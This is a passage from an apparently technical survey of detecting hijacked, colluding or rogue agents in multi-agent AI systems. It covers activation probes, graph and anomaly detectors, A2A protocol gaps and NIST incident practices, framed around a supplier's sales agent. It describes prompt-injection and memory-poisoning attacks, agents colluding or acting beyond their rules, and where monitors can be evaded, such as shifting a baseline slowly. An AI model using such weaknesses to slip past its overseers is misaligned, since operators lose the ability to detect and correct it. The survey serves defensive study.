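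All three detectors work in rounds, and in the tests every agent in a team got the same question. In a real company, the stock agent might send 40 messages while the finance agent sends one. The monitor then has to decide which messages to compare, and a message may look unusual only because it is old or concerns a different job. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on teams whose agents had different roles, and it identified attackers with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but those teams were still answering common-sense and exam questions together.

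### When only two agents talk

Comparing their messages can't show whether the purchasing agent or the supplier's sales agent has changed. The similarity between the messages, s, is the same in both directions, so BlindGuard's formula gives both agents a score of −(1 + s)/2. The monitor can tell that the messages differ, but a buyer and a seller have good reason to write different things. XG-Guard has a similar problem because the theme of a two-agent discussion lies halfway between the two agents' messages.

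G-Safeguard depends less on a majority for comparison, since it has learned what attacks look like. It could in principle flag one agent out of two. But it learned from groups of agents working on quiz questions and tool tasks, and there is little reason to expect a hijacked sales agent to look the same.

The retailer could still compare the sales agent's latest reply with its previous 30, which would make the request for advance payment stand out. This is the baseline method again, with embeddings in place of prices, so it has the same difficulty with updates and slow drift. The purchasing agent could also ask follow-up questions, as AgentXposed does, such as why the payment terms have changed and who approved them. An evasive answer would be a reason to call the supplier, but a hijacked agent might give a convincing answer.

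The purchasing agent could also enlarge the group by asking five suppliers for the same 400 cases. It would then be the centre of a star, and a single supplier that asked for payment in advance would be easy to spot. However, the agents in the star patterns tested were working on a shared problem, not competing for an order.

The supplier is in a better position than the retailer to detect a change in its sales agent. If that agent works with separate agents for pricing, stock and invoices, the supplier can collect all their messages and run a graph detector on them, which might show that the sales agent has begun to behave differently from the other agents. The retailer sees none of those messages, so it would benefit only if the supplier stopped the agent or warned its customers.

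## Can a model's internal activations show that an agent has changed?

A supplier that runs its own sales agent can inspect the calculations behind the agent's messages. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations, and the model uses the final layer's list to choose the next word. The activations depend on all the text the model has processed so far, including text that never appears in its reply. If the sales agent has processed a hidden instruction, its request for advance payment may be as polite as usual, but the activations behind the request also reflect the instruction.

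Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model calculates its activations entirely from its input and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A perfect reader who saw all the input would therefore learn nothing more from the activations. Real monitors are imperfect and often see only the output, so activations can still help. For example, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that when agents failed customer-service tasks without any error message, a monitor that read activations had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.55 for one that compared text.

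An early method, from *Get my drift?* (2024), records a model's activations after it has read only its task and again after it reads an outside document, then subtracts the first set from the second. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, then tests whether the difference looks like the effect of a second, injected task. The supplier could run this check whenever its sales agent opens an email.

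### Distance from a normal state

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built a detector for multi-agent systems called AcMAS. It learns what normal activations look like and measures how far each new response is from them:

1. While the agents do ordinary work, AcMAS records the final-layer activation at the last token of each response. The default is 100 normal runs.
2. It scales each activation to a length of 1, so that only the direction counts, and averages them. The average is called the prototype, μ.
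3. It gives each new activation, h, a score of 1 − cos(h, μ), where cos is the cosine similarity.
4. It flags the agent if the score is above a threshold, which is 0.12 by default.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the sales agent's were (4, 3) and (3, 4) in two normal runs. Scaled to a length of 1, they become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the prototype is (0.7, 0.7).

| New response | Activation | Cosine similarity | Score | Alarm |
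|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quote | (2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| Quote after a hidden instruction | (5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Reply about the agent's first product recall | (0, 5) | 0.71 | 0.29 | Yes |

The last two activations differ from normal in opposite directions, but the score measures only their distance from the prototype, so it can't distinguish a hijacked agent from an honest one doing an unfamiliar job.

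When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each one, combining 70 per cent of the old prototype with 30 per cent of the average for agents that passed the last check. When agents work at their own pace, the prototype stays fixed. AcMAS scores each agent separately, so unlike the graph detectors, it doesn't need a record of who wrote to whom or have to wait for a round to end. The check takes about 3 milliseconds per response.

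### How well it worked

Xu and colleagues tested three families of attack: stealthy prompt injection, in which false information imitates the style of an ordinary query, and tool and memory attacks like those used to test the graph detectors. They varied the share of compromised agents from 0 to 40 per cent. The table gives the F1 scores of AcMAS and the two graph detectors when every agent ran on the language model GPT-OSS-20B.

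| Test | AcMAS, in rounds | G-Safeguard, in rounds | BlindGuard, in rounds | AcMAS, own pace | G-Safeguard, own pace | BlindGuard, own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy injection, common-sense questions | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Stealthy injection, school maths | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Tool attack | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG data | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
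| Memory attack, multi-step questions | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The paper's abstract compares 0.94 with 0.72 for agents acting in rounds, and 0.93 with 0.38 for agents acting at their own pace, but the two comparisons use different baselines. The 0.72 is G-Safeguard's average alone (0.71 from the rows above), while the 0.38 averages G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Against G-Safeguard alone, the second comparison would be 0.93 with 0.43, still a large gap. The abstract also presents these as results for stealthy attacks, though they cover all five tests. The introduction's figures for stealthy attacks, 0.95 against 0.74 and 0.94 against 0.46, come only from the common-sense questions.

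In separate tests with four language models and between 8 and 80 agents, AcMAS was more than 97 per cent accurate. It worked much better with activations from the final layer than with those from earlier layers. On the multi-step questions, F1 was 0.95 with the final layer, 0.86 with middle layers and 0.71 with early ones.

When Xu and colleagues stopped updating the prototype on the multi-step questions, F1 for agents that work in rounds fell to 0.87. It is hard to explain why AcMAS scored 0.93 on the same questions for agents that work at their own pace, since it never updates the prototype for them.

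The product recall in the example corresponds to a weakness that Xu and colleagues measured in AcMAS. When they built a prototype from common-sense questions and used it on agents that use tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent, a false-positive rate of 1.00. Adding 100 normal runs of the new work didn't help, because the 100 old runs still counted. With 300 new runs, the rate fell to 0.07. Discarding the old prototype is quicker, since Xu and colleagues say a new one needs only 50 to 100 runs. The supplier should therefore collect normal runs of every job its sales agent does before relying on the alarms.

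### Reading an instruction and obeying it

An agent can read a hidden instruction and ignore it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tests whether monitors detect that an agent has read such an instruction or that it is obeying it. The study simulated committees in which some agents received a secret instruction to push for the option that the evidence didn't support. Other agents received the same instruction and a note saying that they had decided to refuse. The code for AcMAS wasn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step from the description.

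Their version flagged 88 per cent of the agents told to collude, 85 per cent of those that refused, and 19 per cent of ordinary agents. It also flagged 76 per cent of agents that coordinated privately for an honest reason. AUROC was 0.93 for colluders against ordinary agents but only 0.57 for colluders against refusers. The detector was rebuilt and tested on a different model and a different attack, so the percentages may not apply to the original. But the original tests don't rule out the same problem, because only the compromised agents in the memory attack had instructions to convince the others, as in the tests of the graph detectors. AcMAS may therefore have detected those instructions as well as the false documents.

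The same weakness affects *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which combines probe scores from several agents to find groups that secretly cooperate. Its published probe did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. On new scenarios, the probe separated agents that colluded from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best version caught only 45 per cent of collusion attempts. Gao tested whether a monitor could predict which agents would obey a malicious instruction that all of them had read in a tool's output. The AUROC was 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases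 in which an agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and calls the evidence insufficient.

A monitor that detects only exposure is still useful to the supplier. Mohsin and Rahman note that it helps most when nobody can see the instruction, such as when an attacker has hidden it in a document. An alarm gives the supplier reason to search what the sales agent has recently read, but it doesn't prove that the agent has done anything wrong.

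In another test, some agents had a collusive goal trained into their weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained on agents that were instructed to collude still detected these agents, with an AUROC of up to 0.995. This suggests that activations could reveal a bad update as well as a hidden instruction. However, the old alarm threshold no longer worked. One probe flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21 to 28 per cent of the groups without it.

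### Correcting an agent instead of removing it

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard cut off the agents they flag. AcMAS instead moves a flagged agent's activation towards the prototype and has the agent write its response again:

corrected h = h + λ × (μ − h)

λ = (score − 0.12) ÷ (0.35 − 0.12), kept between 0 and 1

The upper value, 0.35, is near the top of the range of scores for compromised agents. In the two-number example, the hijacked quote has a scaled activation of (1, 0) and a score of 0.29, so λ is 0.75. The correction moves the activation to (0.77, 0.53), which has a score of 0.02. This works because the example first scales h to a length of 1. The published formula omits this step, and real activations are usually much longer than the prototype, so the formula would mostly shrink h instead of changing its direction. The software presumably rescales either h or the prototype.

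*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a similar technique to try to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The technique changes the activation along a single direction, and only if the activation along that direction has fallen below a typical value. It had to change several layers at once to have a useful effect, whereas AcMAS changes only the last layer.

Xu and colleagues report that teams defended by AcMAS completed 97 per cent of their tasks, compared with 83 per cent for teams defended by G-Safeguard. (The averages in the results table are 98 and 83 per cent.) A task counts as completed if the team produces a final answer, right or wrong, so accuracy is more informative.

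| | Common-sense questions | School maths | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Attack, BlindGuard | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

Removing an agent does the most damage when the others depend on its work. In one example, three agents had to name the country where J. R. R. Tolkien was born. The first identified him, the second looked up his birthplace, and the third worked out the country. An attacker had planted a false birthplace in England in the second agent's memory. Removing that agent would leave the third with no birthplace to work from. After AcMAS corrected the second agent, the team gave the right answer, South Africa.

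It isn't clear where the right birthplace came from. The prototype is an average over many runs and can't contain it, so the model probably remembered the fact from training or found it in a genuine record. Neither source would help if an attacker had changed the supplier's price list and deleted the original, because the model never learned those prices. Xu and colleagues compared correction with removal, but not with the simpler remedy of rerunning the agent without the suspect document. That comparison would show how much of the recovery comes from changing the activations.

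AcMAS also applies its correction to replies it flags by mistake. The honest reply about a product recall had the same score as the hijacked quote, so AcMAS would move it three-quarters of the way towards an ordinary quote, even though the customer needed something else.

### Reading the messages that arrive

The retailer can't see the sales agent's activations, but it can watch how its own model reacts to the sales agent's messages. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RGE, do this in *To trust or not to trust* with a method called A-Trust. It relies on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier words when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes these weights in its own way.

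A-Trust gives a message and its context to a separate reader model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measures how much attention each head gives the message, which produces 32 numbers. Six small classifiers turn these numbers into the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The classifiers were trained on more than 20,000 messages, each either sound or faulty in exactly one of these ways. If any probability is above its threshold, A-Trust blocks the message.

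In teams of agents under four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages, while a language model asked to rate the messages caught 50 to 68 per cent. When there was no attack and the team answered correctly, A-Trust wrongly flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages. On physics questions, with every agent linked to every other, the error rate was 40 per cent without an attack. It rose to 75 per cent when an attacker inserted mistakes into one agent's messages, and A-Trust reduced it to 49 per cent.

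The reader model doesn't have to be the same model that wrote the message. A-Trust did about as well on messages from agents running on GPT-4o, a closed model, so the retailer could use it on a supplier's messages without the supplier's help.

Factual accuracy was the hardest quality to judge. At the chosen threshold, its classifier caught 91 per cent of false messages but also flagged 33 per cent of the others. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to another model that can search the web, but a search is unlikely to find the price a supplier has agreed with one customer. The request for £46 a case and payment in advance would probably pass all six checks, because it is relevant, clear and well written, and it accurately states the price the agent is asking.

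A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with more than 80 per cent of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents misbehaved persistently. If the sales agent sends one message per order, the rule would remove it only after 17 of its messages in 20 orders had been flagged. He and colleagues argue that the records would also expose an agent that behaves well at first and then turns malicious, but they didn't test this.

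### What the supplier needs

To use AcMAS, the supplier has to run a model whose activations it can read, usually one with openly published weights. Xu and colleagues argue that companies often choose such models for sensitive work because the data stays on their own machines. A supplier that rents a closed model over the internet would depend on the model's provider, which can read the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on Google's own model usefully complemented other classifiers in detecting misuse for cyberattacks. Those probes checked what users sent to the model, not whether an agent had begun to misbehave partway through a task.

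Each model also needs its own prototype, because activations from different models aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues haven't tested AcMAS on teams that mix models. Activations also vary slightly with the server's workload and how it rounds numbers, but this matters less. Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for *Same Probe, Different Numbers* and found them largely stable under such changes, though two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as you would expect from the probes' overall accuracy.

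AcMAS builds its prototype without examples of attacks, but it needs them to set its threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a labelled sample of normal and compromised agents, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.14 across the five tests. At 0.08, AcMAS wrongly flagged 12 per cent of normal cases, and at 0.16 it missed 15 per cent of compromised ones. An attack unlike those in the sample might need a different threshold, and the supplier wouldn't know until after the attack.

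When agents work in rounds, the baseline prototype changes over time, so an attacker could shift it gradually. Xu and colleagues suggest updating it only with activations that AcMAS has classified as normal, but their update rule already does this.

The retailer gets none of this information from an A2A message. The supplier could attach the sales agent's score to each quote, but the retailer could not check that the score came from the agent that wrote the quote.

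## What can monitors see in working systems, within one company and between two?

A supplier may be able to use a detector from the company that hosts its agents instead of building its own. Google offers Agent Anomaly Detection as a private preview, which customers have to apply to try (Pogorelec, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, 2026). The detector works from logs and traces, so it doesn't need the model's activations.

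### Monitors from cloud providers

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model reads those sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains its verdict in plain language.
3. A closer analysis goes through the individual tool calls and the inputs the agent gave them.

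Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool that lists stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls may produce no errors and break no explicit rule. A catalogue of 20,000 items would take 200 calls, so simply counting them could catch this. It is harder to tell whether the user is copying the catalogue for a competitor or preparing for a stock audit, and the trace may not contain the answer.

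The cheap first layer saves money but limits what the whole system can detect. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of abnormal sessions and 5 per cent of normal ones. If the language model reads only the flagged sessions, confirming 90 per cent of the abnormal ones and clearing 80 per cent of the normal ones, the system's recall is 72 per cent and its false-positive rate is 1 per cent. Even a perfect language model couldn't raise recall above 80 per cent. The first layer could miss the £46 quote, because the sales agent would look up a price and send a reply, as it does every morning.

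Google's tool analyses sessions separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a customer may receive a bad quote before the analysis finishes. The tool covers only agents that run on Google's platform and use its Python development kit. The operator has to switch it on for each agent and record the contents of prompts and replies. A separate Google tool looks for conventional signs of a break-in, such as connections to internet addresses known to be malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

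The default detectors cover four of the ten AI agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The table's last column shows how each risk might appear in the supplier's sales agent.

| OWASP risk | What Google's tool looks for | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Dangerous combinations of tools, altered inputs, hidden instructions | The agent emails the private price list to a stranger |
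| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Borrowed authority, false personas | The agent uses the finance agent's access to change bank details |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | Spreading faults, endless loops and retries | The agent requests the same stock figure 500 times |
| Rogue agents (ASI10) | Abandoned roles, bypassed safeguards | The agent starts offering loans to customers |

Google's tool also looks for excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity. The advance-payment request could count as tool misuse if a hidden instruction caused it, or as rogue agent behavior if the sales agent had departed from its instructions. A legitimate update that made the agent less generous wouldn't clearly fit any of these categories.

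Google plans to let customers define anomalies in ordinary language, add fixed rules, and test both on past traffic. The supplier could then write a rule against asking established customers for advance payment, which would catch Tuesday's request even if the number of tool calls was normal. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well the tool works.

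Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers on how to assemble a monitor from several of its services. Its *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking how often agents exchange messages, how long replies take, how many errors each pair of agents produces and which agents communicate. Software learns the normal range of each measure and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. Such monitoring can reveal a change across many requests even if each request looks normal.

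For A2A agents on AWS's platform, each stage of an exchange (reading the card, delegating the task and collecting the result) produces a record. The supplier can use these records to map which agents deal with each other. If its sales agent started sending customers' details to an unfamiliar payment agent, a new link would appear on the map.

None of these measures would detect a £46 quote that arrived at the usual time. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* therefore recommends choosing measures to suit each agent. For a customer-support agent, these might be the number of emails it sends and how often it retrieves different customers' records. The supplier could track its sales agent's average price and the share of orders that require advance payment. But AWS's baselines adapt over time, so a slow enough price rise could still go undetected.

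AWS also suggests scoring the quality of each agent's work, because the score may fall before message rates or errors change. For serious alarms, AWS advises saving the agent's memory and active sessions before cutting off its access, so that investigators don't lose the evidence. Like Google's overview, AWS's guidance reports no tests of how many abnormal agents these methods detect.

### Following a task from agent to agent

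He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, a team from Visa and George Mason University, propose an overseeing agent that follows a task through a company's agents and tools. It works like this:

1. Before the system starts, SentinelAgent reads the agents' roles and permissions and draws a graph of the permitted connections. A language model suggests normal and harmful routes through the graph, and security staff correct them.
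2. While the system runs, SentinelAgent adds each message and tool call to the graph.
3. Other models check what the agents write and do, and look for hidden instructions in the messages between them.
4. SentinelAgent compares the route so far with the known harmful ones. If it finds a match, it repeats the checks with a lower threshold for suspicion. If these still find nothing, it refers the case to a person.

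The first case study is an email assistant in which one agent classifies each message and another writes replies. An email disguised as a notice from the personnel department contained instructions to forward it with a malicious link, and the assistant did so. SentinelAgent flagged the path from the classifier to the replying agent as abnormal, but ordinary automatic replies follow the same path. The useful signs of an attack were the unauthorised recipient and the instructions inside the email.

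The second case study is of Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A file contained the claim that the only way to read it was to run it as a program. The agent that runs code warned that this could be unsafe and asked for confirmation, but the user typed "yes" and the program uploaded a private file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the whole chain of events, from the unclear request to the unsafe program.

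These cases illustrate the design but don't measure its performance. The researchers produced the attack traces themselves and report neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. They assume that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent, although they acknowledge that malicious text might mislead the language model it relies on.

### Combining text with measurements

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured performance. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal runs, the autoencoder reconstructs similar runs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed numbers.

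Suppose each run were described by only two numbers, its duration and its token use, both scaled from 0 to 1, and that these normally rise and fall together. An autoencoder that could store only one number might store their average. It would reconstruct a normal run of (0.4, 0.4) perfectly, but it would reconstruct a run of (0.9, 0.1) as (0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of (0.4² + 0.4²) ÷ 2, or 0.16.

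LumiMAS uses three autoencoders: one for execution measurements such as duration, token use and tool calls, one for the meaning of what the agents write, and one that combines the compressed results of the other two. Solomon and colleagues trained them on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested them on 200 runs, half of them abnormal. The table shows F1 for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with a more expensive model, GPT-4o, as a judge for comparison. A hallucination is a false statement made up by a model.

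| Failure | Measurements only | Text only | Combined | GPT-4o as judge | False-positive rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.332 | 12% |
| Bias | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.909 | 33% |
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 0.734 | 0.819 | 0.803 | 0.750 | 24% |
| Malicious instruction on a web page | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.681 | 6% |
| Poisoned memory | 0.626 | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.814 | 65% |

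Because half the test runs were abnormal, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. The combined detector did slightly worse than that on bias and much worse on poisoned memory. It did best on malicious web pages, which made the agents follow one deceptive link after another and so changed how much work they did. In the memory attack, agents retrieved false information from a database, probably much as they would have retrieved true information. A sales agent that quoted £46 because someone had altered its price list would be a similar case.

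In Solomon and colleagues' results, the text-only detector performs better than the combined one, although they call the combined detector the most stable of their three. With each application weighted equally, as in their own averages, the text-only detector has an F1 of 0.77 and a false-positive rate of 25 per cent, against 0.75 and 27 per cent for the combined one. The text-only detector's scores also vary less from one failure to another.

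The combined detector's main advantage over a language model is speed. It took 0.06 seconds per decision on average, while the fastest language-model judge took more than eight. This makes it a plausible first layer for a system like Google's. LumiMAS has its own second layer, in which a language model classifies the flagged runs. This layer cut the false-positive rate by about 60 per cent, but it often mistook attacks for hallucinations, so an operator who relied on it might correct a false statement and overlook the attacker.

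The tests were also easier than normal use in one respect, because the researchers set the alarm thresholds with labelled examples of the failures they were about to test for, as in the tests of AcMAS. They also built two of the applications to provoke hallucinations and bias.

### What each party can observe

The operator or its hosting platform has to supply the data for all these monitors. The table shows what different parties could observe about the supplier's sales agent, with the retailer as the counterparty.

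| | Operator (supplier) | Hosting platform | Counterparty (retailer) | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between the firms | Yes | If the operator records them there | Yes | If either firm provides them |
| Tool calls and documents read | Yes | If the operator records them there | No | If the operator provides them |
| Instructions and memory | Yes | If the operator stores them there | No | If the operator provides them |
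| Activations | If it runs the model itself | If it runs the model | No | Only with special access |
| Changes of model | Usually | If it supplies the model | If the operator announces them | From the operator's records |
| Dealings with other customers | Yes | If the operator records them there | No | If the operator provides them |
| Delivery and payment | Yes | Rarely | Yes | From both firms' records |

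The supplier is best placed to find out why the price rose, but it may have little reason to look if it profits from the higher price. The retailer has more reason to investigate but sees only the messages and what happens afterwards. An auditor could be neutral, but would usually arrive after the event and depend on records the two firms chose to keep.

If one cloud company hosted both agents, it might hold data from both sides of the exchange. It would still need permission to combine two customers' data, and a competitor of either firm might not want its supplier's host to be able to do that. Google's tool analyses an agent only after that agent's operator has enabled it, so the retailer can't switch it on for the supplier's agent.

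### What ordinary logs leave out

Suppose the supplier's sales agent passes the retailer's order to a credit-checking agent at a third company, and that agent consults a fourth company's agent before replying. The retailer's log shows one request and one quote. The supplier's log also shows a request to the credit checker, and the credit checker's log shows the request to the fourth company. No single log shows that the retailer's payment history reached a company the retailer had never heard of.

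Shapira (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* that individual calls in office software may leave traces, but these are scattered across systems and don't show the whole chain of calls or everything the agents shared. Checking each agent's permissions separately can also mislead. An agent that can only read customer data looks safe, but it can pass that data to another agent that can post in public.

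Shapira also writes that a compromised agent produces no detectable anomaly if it stays within its normal behaviour. This is fair for the usual warning signs, such as a login at an odd hour or an unusual volume of data. But the claim is too strong in general, because LumiMAS used the agents' text and execution records to detect most runs with malicious web pages. Shapira has a commercial interest in the problem as chief technology officer of Reco, a security company.

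### A record both sides can check

Even when both firms keep complete logs, either could edit its own copy before a dispute. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text into a short code, like the digest in a signed web request, and each code in the chain also depends on the one before:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, mₙ)

H is the hash function, mₙ is the nth message with its sender and time, and cₙ is the code stored with it.

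Suppose the first message is the request for 400 cases, the second is the quote of £46 with payment in advance, and the third is the purchasing agent's acceptance. The sales agent signs c₂ and the purchasing agent signs c₃. If the supplier later changes the quote to £42, both codes change. The supplier can recalculate them, but it can't produce the retailer's signature on the new c₃.

The chain protects both firms only if both sign it. If the supplier alone had signed, it could rewrite its copy from the beginning and sign it again. The retailer can't prove that the supplier received its acceptance until the sales agent signs a later message that includes c₃ in its code. Agreements made by telephone don't appear in the chain unless somebody adds them.

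A signed chain lets the firms agree on what their agents wrote, but they can't use it to establish why. The purchasing agent could ask the sales agent for its reason and add the answer to the chain, but that would prove only that the sales agent gave that answer.

To learn more, someone has to examine the sales agent's trace, which may contain other customers' prices. The supplier could keep the trace private and give the retailer a hash of the full trace with each quote. In a dispute, an auditor could read the trace and check that it matched the hash. The auditor would then know that the supplier hadn't edited the trace since sending the quote, but not whether it was complete and accurate in the first place.

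### Gaps in A2A, and a proposed remedy

Even careful logging can point to the wrong agent if the protocol doesn't carry the right information. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification for weaknesses. It assumes that every party follows the specification and uses all its optional safeguards, so its findings don't depend on faulty software or careless operators.

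With the help of a language model, the researchers turned the specification into 929 statements, then into a map of 37 possible states of an exchange and 76 possible moves between them. Their software searched the map for harmful sequences of moves that no rule prevents and checked each against the specification. Experts confirmed 11 of the weaknesses it found. The reported precision of 73.3 per cent is consistent with the experts having rejected four of 15 candidates. When the researchers asked a language model to find weaknesses without the map, it suggested nine, all of them wrong.

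Three of the findings affect monitoring directly:

- An agent can advertise skills it doesn't have, even on a signed card.
- Identity doesn't travel along a chain of agents, because each agent knows only the one that contacted it. If the credit-checking agent asked for a password, the purchasing agent might receive a request that seemed to come from the sales agent, and a monitor would record the anomaly against the wrong agent.
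- The specification doesn't tie a conversation's stored history to the client that started it. The sales agent's behaviour towards the retailer could therefore change because of messages from another client, even though nobody had altered the agent itself.

The other findings include tasks that can wait forever because the specification sets no time limit. Lotfi and colleagues checked the three findings above with formal models but didn't test them on working agents, so a careful developer may already have closed some of the gaps. The team reported the two findings it considers most severe, on identity and stored history, to A2A's maintainers and is working with them on changes to the specification.

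Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose four layers of protection that could sit alongside A2A and MCP:

| Layer | What it would add | What the retailer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A card that separately binds the agent to its developer, code, operator and setting | Whether the supplier has replaced the agent's code |
| Discovery | Signed credentials from whoever supplied each skill or tool | Who vouches for the claim that the agent can quote prices |
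| Negotiation | Authority that can shrink but never grow as agents delegate | Whether a delivery agent has more power than the sales agent gave it |
| Accountability | A signed hash chain of the agent's actions | Whether someone has altered the record since |

The identity layer could help most with updates, because the retailer could see that the agent's code had changed without relying on the supplier's word, and would know to collect a new baseline. But it wouldn't reveal a hidden instruction or a new entry in the price list, since neither changes the code. A credential for a skill also can't show that the agent is using the skill honestly today.

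In the accountability layer, a protected part of the computer's operating system holds the signing key, so a hijacked agent couldn't simply sign a false history. But the supplier would normally control that computer, so the retailer would still have to trust the supplier's setup. InterSAGE is a design without published test results, and Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance measurements to later papers.

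### What NIST asks for

In September 2026, *AI agents, we're going to need to see some ID* in The Business Times reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering cryptographically verifiable digital passports for agents. Like a signed request, such a passport would identify an agent without guaranteeing what it does next.

NIST's work on rogue agents is further along. On 16 October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that use agents can follow them too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order. The term doesn't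 imply that an agent is cleverer than a person.

The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes a significant action without being told to and breaches its operator's rules or safeguards by doing so. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders as examples. A control incident can also harm another company, as in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

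Under this definition, an action counts as instructed if an attacker asked for it. If a hidden instruction made the sales agent demand advance payment, that wouldn't in itself be a control incident, but the same demand could be one if the agent had broken the supplier's rules on its own to get a higher margin. The distinction helps a developer decide what to repair, but the retailer can't tell the two cases apart from outside and would lose the same amount of money in both.

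For detection, operators following the practices should set boundaries for each agent and plant canaries outside them. A canary is a decoy, such as a false password, that an agent within its boundaries should never find. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that operators should monitor the model, its software, the machine and the network, and keep logs where the agent can't alter them. They should also use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should test their monitors against simulated attacks and have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, which SentinelAgent's design assumes never happens.

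Accounts differ on how far the practices cover affected third parties. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece from a security vendor, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. But a Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), lists notifying all affected parties among the reporting steps. The practices also include sharing incident details with the government and, where appropriate, the public. The retailer might therefore get a warning after a control incident at the supplier, but the practices wouldn't oblige the supplier to send one. A warning wouldn't give the retailer access to the sales agent's trace.

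More guidance may follow, and a NIST review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, published in March 2026, found repeated calls for it (NIST, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its general advice on security incidents and to examine how logging should change for AI, including what evidence investigators need. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans, where participants asked for clear responsibilities when several vendors are involved and for access to useful evidence. The retailer would need both of these to find out why the sales agent quoted £46.

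## How often is an alarm right, and what should follow it?

Suppose the supplier's own monitor raises an alarm about the sales agent. Before stopping the agent, the supplier needs to know how likely the alarm is to be right. That depends on the monitor's error rates and on how often agents go wrong.

### A test on agents that fail quietly

Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a collection of customer-service runs, to study failures that cause no crash or warning. An agent running on the language model Llama 3.1 8B served customers of an airline and a shop, with another model playing the customer. A run counted as a success if the agent left the company's database in the correct state, whatever it had told the customer. In a typical failure, an agent looked up the customer's details and politely passed the case to a human colleague without changing the booking. Only 64 of the 660 runs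 in the main test succeeded.

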